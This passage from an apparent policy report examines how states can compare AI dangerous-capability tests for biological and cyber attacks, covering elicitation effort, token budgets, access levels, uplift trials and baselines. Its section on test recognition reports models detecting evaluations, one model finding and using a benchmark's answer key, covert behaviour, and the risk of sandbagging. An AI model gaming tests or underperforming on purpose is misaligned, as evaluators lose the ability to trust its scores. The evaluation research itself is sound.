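NTI's group asks for evidence that a capability would weaken a bottleneck on the way to harm, or make the harm more severe, before concluding that it raises the risk of an attack. Experts disagree about where the bottleneck is in biological attacks. A written test covers the most important parts of the threat model if attackers mainly lack information, but not if they lack practical skill or materials.

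*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) takes the second view. It treats access to information as an early stage, after which attackers still need equipment, materials and a deep understanding of laboratory work. Its survey found no empirical study that linked information from language models to success at later stages. RAND had also reported, after a red-team exercise, that the models of that time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Zhang cites historical research that identified tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire through practice and cannot easily write down, as a binding constraint on weapons programmes.

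Other researchers think tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a biological test case and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that assessments relying on this barrier give false security. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can acquire some difficult skills alone, but he is one attacker, known because he succeeded, and he worked with chemicals, not living organisms. The accuracy of the models' guidance also doesn't show that a beginner could follow it.

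*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of hazardous-knowledge questions, defends testing knowledge even if materials and equipment are the main obstacle. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken that obstacle, and some knowledge helps people get around it. These are good reasons to keep testing knowledge, but B would still need evidence from the laboratory before treating a low-scoring model as safe there.

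Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the change in risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) contrasts the view that an AI tool must affect the whole chain on its own with work by Sandberg and Nelson, who showed mathematically that easing several steps raises the chance of success. Suppose an attack has seven independent steps, six with a 50 per cent chance of success and one, the bottleneck, with a 1 per cent chance. The attacker succeeds about once in 6,400 attempts. If AI raises three of the easier steps to 80 per cent, that rises to about once in 1,560. The risk has roughly quadrupled, although the bottleneck is unchanged and success is still rare. The increase looks serious when measured as a ratio but very small when measured as a difference.

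None of this evidence settles the question for current models, but two states don't have to settle it if they keep planning and laboratory work as separate columns in the grid. They should also review the columns with each generation of models, because a grid built from known routes to biological weapons would miss a new one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found no credible claims that models were suggesting new routes.

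### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks need their own list of stages. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a standard sequence of seven: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The bottleneck depends on the type of attack, so they analysed phishing, malware and five other types separately. They found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access to a system). Two states that both relied on such tests would share many cells for exploitation and almost none for the later stages.

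Institutes can prove success more directly in cyber tests than in tests for biological or chemical weapons. An institute can build a simulated network, let the model attack it and count a success when the model retrieves a hidden piece of text, called a flag. For biological and chemical weapons, institutes have to rely on written plans or harmless substitutes. A cyber test can also run without human participants, because the model carries out the attack. The attacker's skill then matters less, and the states should record how much computing the model used and how much help it had.

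A captured flag is still only partial evidence. Test networks are usually simpler than a large company's systems, and a flag does not measure the damage an attack would cause. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how much easier AI makes each stage of an attack, using time, success rate, the skill required and how easily an attacker can repeat the task on other targets. The last measure affects the field for harm. A state that counts only attacks on critical infrastructure could clear a model that lets criminals commit thousands more ordinary frauds, while another state might consider that model dangerous.

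States also have much better evidence about which cells matter for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and the Paris Peace Forum (2026) has started a network to build shared evidence of such misuse. Two governments that disagree about a stage can check how often attackers have used AI there. There are few biological attacks to study, and most non-state groups that attempted them had limited success, so governments have to rely much more on expert judgement to choose the biological cells.

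## Matching the effort spent on elicitation

Two institutes that test the same cell of the grid can still reach opposite findings if one works harder to draw out the model's ability. A high score is fairly good evidence of ability, as long as the model did not find the answers somewhere. A low score may come from a weak model or a weak test. For example, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. But UK AISI reported that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

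A finding of no uplift therefore depends more on elicitation than a finding of uplift does. In the first section's loss calculation, weak elicitation raises m, the probability of clearing a dangerous model, so State B needs to know more about A's elicitation when A clears a model than when A flags one.

### The choices that move a score

Assessors make at least nine choices that can change a model's score:

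| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Clearer instructions stop the model from misreading a task |
| Tools and scaffold | Software around the model lets it run code, search, keep notes and revise its work |
| Reasoning effort | More reasoning before an answer usually raises the score and the cost |
| Token budget | A small budget ends a long attempt before the model has finished |
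| Number of attempts | More attempts make at least one success likelier |
| Safeguards | With safeguards on, a refusal counts as a failure even if the model knows the answer |
| Further training | Extra training can bring out abilities that prompts miss |
| Access to weights | Staff can examine and alter the model's internal workings |
| Time and staff | A short-handed team can try fewer of the other options |

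UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. An institute that skips elicitation may in effect be assessing an older, weaker model.

The number of attempts allowed can reverse a finding by itself. If a model succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts at a task, an institute that allows one attempt will measure a 10 per cent success rate. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the threshold is 50 per cent, an institute that allows one attempt will clear the model and one that allows seven or more will flag it.

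This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest also has an average success rate of 10 per cent, but ten attempts at each task would not raise its score. B therefore needs the success rate for each task as well as the average.

How many attempts to allow, and whether to give feedback on them, depends on the threat model. A hacker can often try an attack many times and see immediately whether it worked. Someone growing a pathogen may need weeks and fresh materials for each attempt, and may not know which of ten plans is correct. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by UK AISI, let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Repeated submissions added 25 points when models were told whether each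 answer was right, but only 9 points when they were not. An institute that gives such feedback in a biological test may give the model help that a real attacker could not.

### Token budgets

A token is a word or part of a word, and a token budget limits how much text a model can read and write in one attempt. Budgets keep tests affordable. Until recently they rarely affected the results much, because many models lost track of what they were doing in long tasks and gained little from extra tokens.

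UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this seems to have changed with models released since November 2025. The institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on some of its private hacking tasks, and the security company Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve a further 8 per cent or so of UK AISI's tasks.

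Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In UK AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. The larger budget could easily move the model across a threshold. UK AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

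Even at the 50-million limit, an attempt cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The expense comes from repeating attempts across many tasks. Running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000 per model.

In a follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI estimated models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimate for the most capable models from about 2 hours to 14, and made the past year's upward trend about 60 per cent steeper. UK AISI says its longest task takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation. However, The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that found the same effect, with the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rising from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when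 the budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take humans longer also take models more tokens. *The Last Ones*, a simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that UK AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Larger budgets don't help on every test. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Separately, they compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. The average gains, in points, were:

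| Test | Larger token budget | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems. Even so, an institute that only increased the token budget would have missed nearly all of the improvement on HealthBench, and one that only split its budget into more attempts would have missed most of the improvement on FrontierMath.

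None of these tests covers biological or chemical weapons. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. They might therefore help less with written plans for laboratory work, though they also helped a good deal on Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools. Institutes will have to measure the effect separately for each kind of weapons test, and again for new models, which generally make better use of large token budgets.

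### The institutes' rules

UK AISI wrote its elicitation protocol, a checklist, to make experiments comparable across its own teams. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a pilot study. They find and fix gross failures, give the model suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that might raise its score. They keep practice data separate from test data and report both the techniques that worked and those that did not. But UK AISI treats some of its advice on the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms, and two teams could follow the checklist yet differ in skill.

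An evaluator who corrects too many of a model's failures ends up doing the task for it. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, separated spurious failures from real ones. A spurious failure, such as a crashed tool, doesn't reflect the model's ability, so evaluators can correct it even in the final test. They should try to overcome real failures on practice tasks, but leave any that remain when the final test begins. If A and B classify the same failure differently, they can report different scores for identical behaviour.

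The Network's guide of July 2026 has more specific rules, though it covers automated question tests and leaves most of the problems of testing agents to other documents. NAAIMES recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of about two to five questions, which staff use to see how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, usually 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, on which they try out prompts and settings;
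- an evaluation set, usually 20 to 30 per cent, which they use only for the final score.

With the 300 questions in the first section's example, the staff might use 5 for exploration, 220 for tuning and 75 for the final score. This protects the score from prompts that happen to suit particular questions, but makes it less precise. If the model answers half the questions correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 11 points with 75 questions and 6 points with all 300. The guide treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, so an institute with a large question bank can keep more for the final test.

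Evaluators should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. According to the guide, they should document the reasoning effort, the company hosting the model, and whether safeguards were on. B can see from this record how many prompts A tried.

NAAIMES wants evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but it allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out what each can do. This is sensible because a prompt that works well on one model can work badly on another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models recognise tests and found that questions earlier researchers had chosen for one model understated the ability of some others. If A and B agreed to use identical prompts on every model, their scores might match closely because both had underestimated the same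 model.

### How access limits elicitation

An institute can use only the techniques that the developer's terms of access allow. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels of access in January 2026. Each level includes everything in the one before it:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
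|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Question it and read its answers and reasoning, including in versions without refusals or filters | Its standing instructions, the dangerous subjects in its training data, and its safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Train it on their own data, change how it selects words, and see the probabilities of its outputs | How the developer ran its own tests, and the settings for normal use | At least 20 business days |
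| AL3 (white-box) | Examine and change its internal states, and set their own objectives for further training | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes that period as appropriate for most tests. Actual periods have often been much shorter. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they rely on existing tools and tend to find only obvious dangers. The proposal is based on public information, and developers may have given some institutes better terms in private.

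More access makes a clearance more credible. Training the model on relevant data, for example, can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. But training can also teach the model something new, in which case the score partly reflects the trainers' expertise. B should find out what data A used and whether an attacker could obtain similar data.

The access an institute needs also depends on how the developer releases the model. If users can reach a model only through the developer's service, questioning a version without safeguards may already give evaluators more freedom than most attackers have. If the weights are public, a black-box test is not enough, because attackers can retrain the model.

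Unequal access can also be a reason for one state to recognize another's results. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the access the institute seeks, including the ability to turn safeguards off and train the model further. A smaller state may be unable to get the same terms. If A tested at AL2 and B could test only at AL1, B's lower score would be a poor reason to reject A's finding that the model crosses the threshold.

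### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation can also fail because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at UK AISI, showed twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among each developer's closed models, the newest scored highest.

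These results show that models can recognise tests when asked to, but the researchers did not measure whether models do so unprompted or act on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on both questions. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from one coding test and 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. That experiment measured how models choose to behave, so it is only indirect evidence about tests of what they can do.

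Recognizing a test can distort a model's score in either direction. In one web-research test, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and used the answer key, which made it look better at research than it was. A model might also deliberately underperform, or sandbag, and make a dangerous ability look absent. Sandbagging is the greater worry because it could lead testers to clear a dangerous model.

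An average score cannot reveal the problem. Suppose one model succeeds at 30 per cent of tasks whether they look like tests or ordinary use, while another succeeds at 10 per cent of those that look like tests and 50 per cent of those that look like ordinary use. If an institute uses equal numbers of both kinds, each model will score 30 per cent. To tell them apart, the institute has to present the same tasks in both forms and compare the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that this is impossible when a task exists only as a test, which could be true of many weapons tasks.

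They also point out that such distortion weakens only some claims. A model that genuinely completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test. Recognising the test can much more easily undermine a claim that the model stays below a threshold. In their example, a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of test cases, below a limit of 10 per cent, but would do so in 25 per cent of real cases.

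To avoid sharing this blind spot, A and B should report any signs that a model recognised a test and, where possible, use at least one test that looks like ordinary work. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report when a model mentions being in a test, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### What two states could exchange

A could help B judge A's elicitation by sharing a log of effort, a gain curve and a description of the actor whose effort A imitated.

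The log would list the staff hours, days of access, access level, computing costs and every setting that A tried or discarded. Some prompts may be hazardous, so A might share parts of the log only in confidence. B could see from the log that, for example, A never gave the model a search tool. But hours are a poor measure of quality, because an experienced team may achieve more in 20 hours than a new one does in 200. An institute that expects others to count its hours also has a reason to inflate them. B should focus more on which techniques A tried and how much each one improved the results.

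A gain curve shows how A's score rose as it spent more tokens or time. Suppose A and B both scored 48 per cent at the start. After one, two and three weeks, A scored 63, 70 and 71 per cent, while B scored 53, 58 and 63 per cent. A had nearly stopped gaining, but B was still gaining five points a week when its access ended, so B's final score is best read as a minimum.

McFadyen and colleagues provide a numerical check for token budgets. They subtract the score at half the maximum budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) to get the gain per tenfold increase. They treat a gain under one point as weak growth. If a model scores 40 per cent with 25 million tokens and 43 per cent with 50 million, the gain is about 10 points, so its score is still improving.

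This check is very sensitive to chance. A gain of one point per tenfold increase adds only 0.3 points in the last doubling, or one or two successes if the institute runs 100 tasks five times each. A flat curve may also result from a time limit or a poor scaffold, and the score could start rising again with a better tool. B should be especially suspicious of a curve that is flat near zero, because the model may have been stuck on the same obstacle in every attempt.

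The type of attacker A says it tested for explains why A stopped elicitation where it did. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a method in which a red team stands in for a user trying to get dangerous help from the model. The team's success is then an estimate of the most that such a user could achieve. UK AISI similarly considers attackers' skill with elicitation techniques, subject knowledge and computing resources. If A imitated a beginner and B worries about a well-funded group, A's clearance does not cover B's case, however carefully A worked.

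Specialists may struggle to imitate a beginner, though. They cannot easily forget what they know, so they may write better prompts than a beginner would. They may also find less than a persistent beginner would, because they have only a week to the beginner's six months. Assumptions about the actor's budget also go out of date. In Zhang's taxonomy, the poorest attackers have less than $1,000, but at UK AISI's average of $10 per attempt, $1,000 would pay for about 100 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each. An institute that gave its imaginary amateur a small token budget would therefore underestimate what the amateur could afford. Falling prices and publicly available scaffolds will keep making such limits less realistic, so A should date its description of the actor and review it.

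If A's curve was still rising, B may not need to repeat the whole test. Suppose the model succeeded in 20 per cent of A's attempts with 10 million tokens and gained five percentage points with each doubling. At that rate it would reach a 30 per cent threshold with 40 million tokens. B could ask A to continue to 50 million, or run only that part itself. UK AISI is still developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, so B should use the projection only to decide what to test next, and wait for the longer run before accepting a clearance.

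## Matching uplift trials and their baselines

An uplift trial measures what participants manage to do with a model, which may be far less than skilled staff can get out of it. State B therefore can't predict the result of State A's trial from A's elicitation log. B has to know who took part, what tasks they were given, how A scored them, and what help the comparison group had.

### The largest laboratory trial

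The trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier is the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory. The research group Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

The researchers advertised around Boston for adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four-fifths of the recruits were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The model group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked AI tools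 on the devices and the network, including AI summaries in search results.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and were taught only about safety. Their five tasks together imitated the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a substitute. They had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was finishing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

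| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large for the model group if the models made no difference. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with the models and five without, and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

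Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian statistical model. They estimated that access to the language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval), and about an 85 per cent probability that access helps at all. This analysis is weaker evidence than a registered outcome because the researchers added it afterwards, but it uses far more of the data. B could reasonably use it to rule out a tripling of the success rate for the models of mid-2025, but not a doubling.

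The model group also got further before failing. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. They struggled to assemble DNA because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn that newer models with specialised biological training make fewer such errors, so their result does not estimate the worst that current systems could do.

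### How each choice moves the estimate

Real attackers do not volunteer for trials, so every institute has to find substitutes. For the RAND-led study *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees pointed out that students and professionals have different motives and constraints from real adversaries. Cost also limits the choice of participants. One interviewee had recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

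Screening rules can change the baseline even when two institutes both describe their recruits as novices. Hong and colleagues admitted biology students with little bench experience, while an institute that took only humanities students would probably see fewer successes without the model. General ability matters too. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to grow the cells successfully. A and B could give their recruits the same short test and compare the scores.

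Random assignment stops the groups from differing in ways that look like uplift. If volunteers could choose, keen users of AI would probably pick the model group, and the trial would partly measure their enthusiasm. Some researchers instead test each person both with and without the model. This gives a more precise estimate from fewer people and works for separate exam questions, but not for laboratory skills, because people who learn to grow cells with the model keep that skill when they are tested without it.

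Practice with AI also changes the estimate. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. A trial without training measures the uplift to beginners, which may understate the danger from someone with months to prepare. If only the model group is trained, the trial measures the combined effect of the training and the model, so both groups should receive the same training, as they did in Boston.

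The difficulty of the task can hide uplift completely. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25. Suppose that a model doubles the odds on every task:

| Task | Success without model | Success with model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 2% | 3.9% | 1.9 points |
| Medium | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
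| Very easy | 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 points |

An institute that picks the medium task will measure about nine times as much uplift, in percentage points, as one that picks the very hard task, even though the model improves the odds of success equally on both. Neither institute can reliably tell in advance how hard its task is. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6 per cent did. Growing cells, however, was much easier than they had expected.

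A task also tests only one pathway. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on others. The Boston researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their result does not show whether a model helps people obtain them.

A longer trial can shrink the measured uplift. If the model mainly saves time, the model group will be ahead after three weeks, but the internet group may have caught up after eight. A short trial would then suit a threat model with a hurried attacker but overstate how much the model helps a patient one. A short trial can also miss uplift if even the model group needs more time than the trial allows.

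Incentives and cheating can also change the estimate, though less visibly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance and that participants in the comparison group may use commercial AI tools after hours. If a share c of that group secretly uses the model and does as well as the model group, the measured difference is only (1 − c) times the true one. For example, if the true success rates are 30 per cent with the model and 20 per cent without it, cheating by three in ten of the comparison group would reduce the measured uplift from 10 points to 7. In Boston, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

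Graders should not know which group produced the work. Hong and colleagues mixed samples from both groups before anyone assessed them, and used instruments to measure the number of living cells and the amount of DNA and virus. But people still have to decide what counts as success. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target, because the trial's constraints had made that target too high. An institute that kept the original target would have recorded the same number of successes or fewer.

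The choice of main outcome alone can determine the finding. An institute that chose all three core tasks as its main outcome, as Hong and colleagues did, would report no sign of uplift. On the same data, an institute that chose cell growth among regular attenders would report a significant gain of 17 points. That second choice would be hard to defend, because dropping people who missed sessions undoes part of the randomisation. An institute that scored step-by-step progress would probably also report some uplift. Registering the outcome in advance stops A from picking the most convenient one afterwards, but A and B could still register different outcomes.

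Small trials usually fail to detect moderate uplift. Hong and colleagues chose about 75 people per group, assuming that the models would raise success from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success on the core tasks, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting one that tripled them. Finding "no significant difference" in a trial of this size is therefore weak grounds for clearing a model. Many institutes' trials will be no larger, since the 16 studies in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had a median of 110 participants. Showing that two protocols agree usually takes even more people.

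*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies should drop formal hypothesis tests and describe in detail how AI changes the way people work, because nobody currently uses these studies to make a simple yes-or-no decision. Detailed description does help explain a result, as the YouTube finding shows. But a state that accepts a foreign clearance is making a yes-or-no decision, and without some estimate of the uplift and its uncertainty, B can't tell a careful null result from an uninformative one.

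### Trials on a computer

Trials without a laboratory have found much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and with only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did coding and design tasks, each either with models or with only the internet.

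Novices did better with the models on seven of the eight sets, and their adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On a test of practical virology, novices with the models averaged 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for novices with the internet alone and 22.2 per cent for experts without AI. This comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

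Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio too, since the accuracy rates were 17 and 5 per cent, a ratio of about 3.4. The gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of success rates widens as success becomes more common. Success rates of 60 and 30 per cent give a ratio of 2 but an odds ratio of 3.5. If state A reported odds ratios and state B read them as ratios of success rates, B would overestimate the uplift.

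The design has weaknesses that B should consider before relying on the number. A few participants found some of the questions posted online. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have used them better than ordinary novices would. Blinding graders is also harder for written work. Answers from the model group averaged about 38 words longer and contained many more step-by-step lists, so an expert grader could often guess the group. Most question sets in this study had fixed answers, which reduces this problem, but free-form attack plans have no fixed answers.

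According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, UK AISI reported that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. It also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, and that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts for troubleshooting experiments.

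The finding about protocols is the easiest of these to compare with Zhang and colleagues' result, because both compare novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet. But B can't work out the gain in points from the ratio alone. The laboratory finding shows what novices could do with a model, but not how much the model helped them. In Boston, five people finished the core tasks without a model, so B would need to know how many of UK AISI's novices could have succeeded without one.

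### Why written and laboratory trials can disagree

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as a researcher on the Boston trial recalls in a post for METR (2026). The model group in that trial could use o3 and newer models, yet finished the core tasks no more often than the internet group. These results can both be right, because the exam measured how well the model answered questions and the trial measured how often people using models finished tasks.

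An invented example shows how both results can be right. In a one-day written test, 17 per cent of the model group and 5 per cent of the internet group produce a workable plan. In an eight-week laboratory trial, both groups can search and retry many times, and 90 per cent of the model group and 80 per cent of the internet group reach a workable plan. But only 7 per cent of people with a workable plan also have the manual skill to carry it out, so the final success rates are 6.3 and 5.6 per cent. The model more than triples success in the written test but adds less than one percentage point in the laboratory, a difference too small for a trial of 150 people to detect.

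The trials contain some evidence for this explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper that contained the method for one set of problems, the only set where models did not help. The internet group scored 0.58 on it and the model group 0.53. This suggests that much of the gain on the other problems came from finding information. Participants in Boston who used models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but asked for the right materials about as often.

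People also get less from a model than it can give. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often beat novices using models. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49 per cent and the assisted novices 25 per cent. In Boston, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph to the model, and people who used the models more were not detectably more successful. Test questions that experts write in technical language may therefore overstate what a novice gains, since the novice doesn't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong.

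### Choosing a baseline

The same success rate with a model can mean a large uplift or almost none. Suppose that 30 per cent of novices succeed at a task with a new model:

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| The developer's earlier model | 25% | 5 points | 1.2 |
| A freely available model | 28% | 2 points | 1.07 |

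A could flag the model for adding 10 points while B clears it for adding 2, even if they agree on every measurement. The published definitions allow this. NAAIMES (2026) describes uplift studies as comparing AI with a "status quo" and gives the internet as an example, but the status quo in 2026 includes free AI models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase beyond what conventional tools already enable, which suggests the internet-only baseline. Paskov and colleagues found that practitioners' baselines also varied widely, from basic internet search to access to human experts or other software.

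The internet-only baseline shows how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do. The earlier model shows what has changed since the developer's last assessment, which helps in deciding whether existing safeguards are still enough. A freely available model shows what this one release adds. There is a good argument for using it, because if attackers can already download a model that gets them to 28 per cent, blocking the new one prevents only two points of extra success. But using this baseline risks treating the free model as harmless just because it is already available. A government that could still restrict a free service, or screen orders for dangerous materials more strictly, needs to know about all 10 points.

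A recent trial shows how much can depend on the choice of baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a small human study of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Ten people without a technical education used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with no help except the model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

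Those averages depend on very few people. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85 per cent of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would be about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant, and it does not mention random assignment in its account of the method.

The company concluded from these results that neither model gives novices material uplift. The study had no internet-only group, so it did not measure uplift in the sense that NAAIMES or Vaccaro and colleagues use. It still supports part of the conclusion. Uplift can't exceed the score people reach with the model, so if nearly everyone scores zero with Beam, Beam cannot have helped the typical participant much on this task in five hours. The evidence that Kimi K3 gives no material uplift is weaker.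 If one novice in ten can get a long way towards such a plan, that might be a serious danger, and with ten participants the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from under 1 to about 45 per cent.

Reflection AI rates a model's risk "Limited" if the model causes no material shift relative to comparable open-weight models. A lower score than Kimi K3's therefore counts in Beam's favour, however much uplift Kimi K3 itself provides. A state that uses an internet-only baseline could not adopt this finding, because the study has no data on what people achieve without a model.

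The company compared two models and concealed their names, so participants could not tell which they had. This is an advantage over an internet-only comparison, in which people always know their group and their expectations of AI may affect how hard they work. An institute that could afford it would do best to run three groups, one with the new model, one with a free model and one with the internet alone.

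### Why baselines drift and differ between countries

When uplift is measured against the best free model, the baseline rises as free models improve, which can hide a large total increase made up of small ones. Suppose novices' success rate is 20 per cent with the internet alone, and four successive models raise it to 23, 26, 29 and 32 per cent, each becoming freely available before the next is tested. Each model adds only 3 points over the best free model, so none reaches a threshold of 10 points, even though the fourth adds 12 points over the internet alone. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem.

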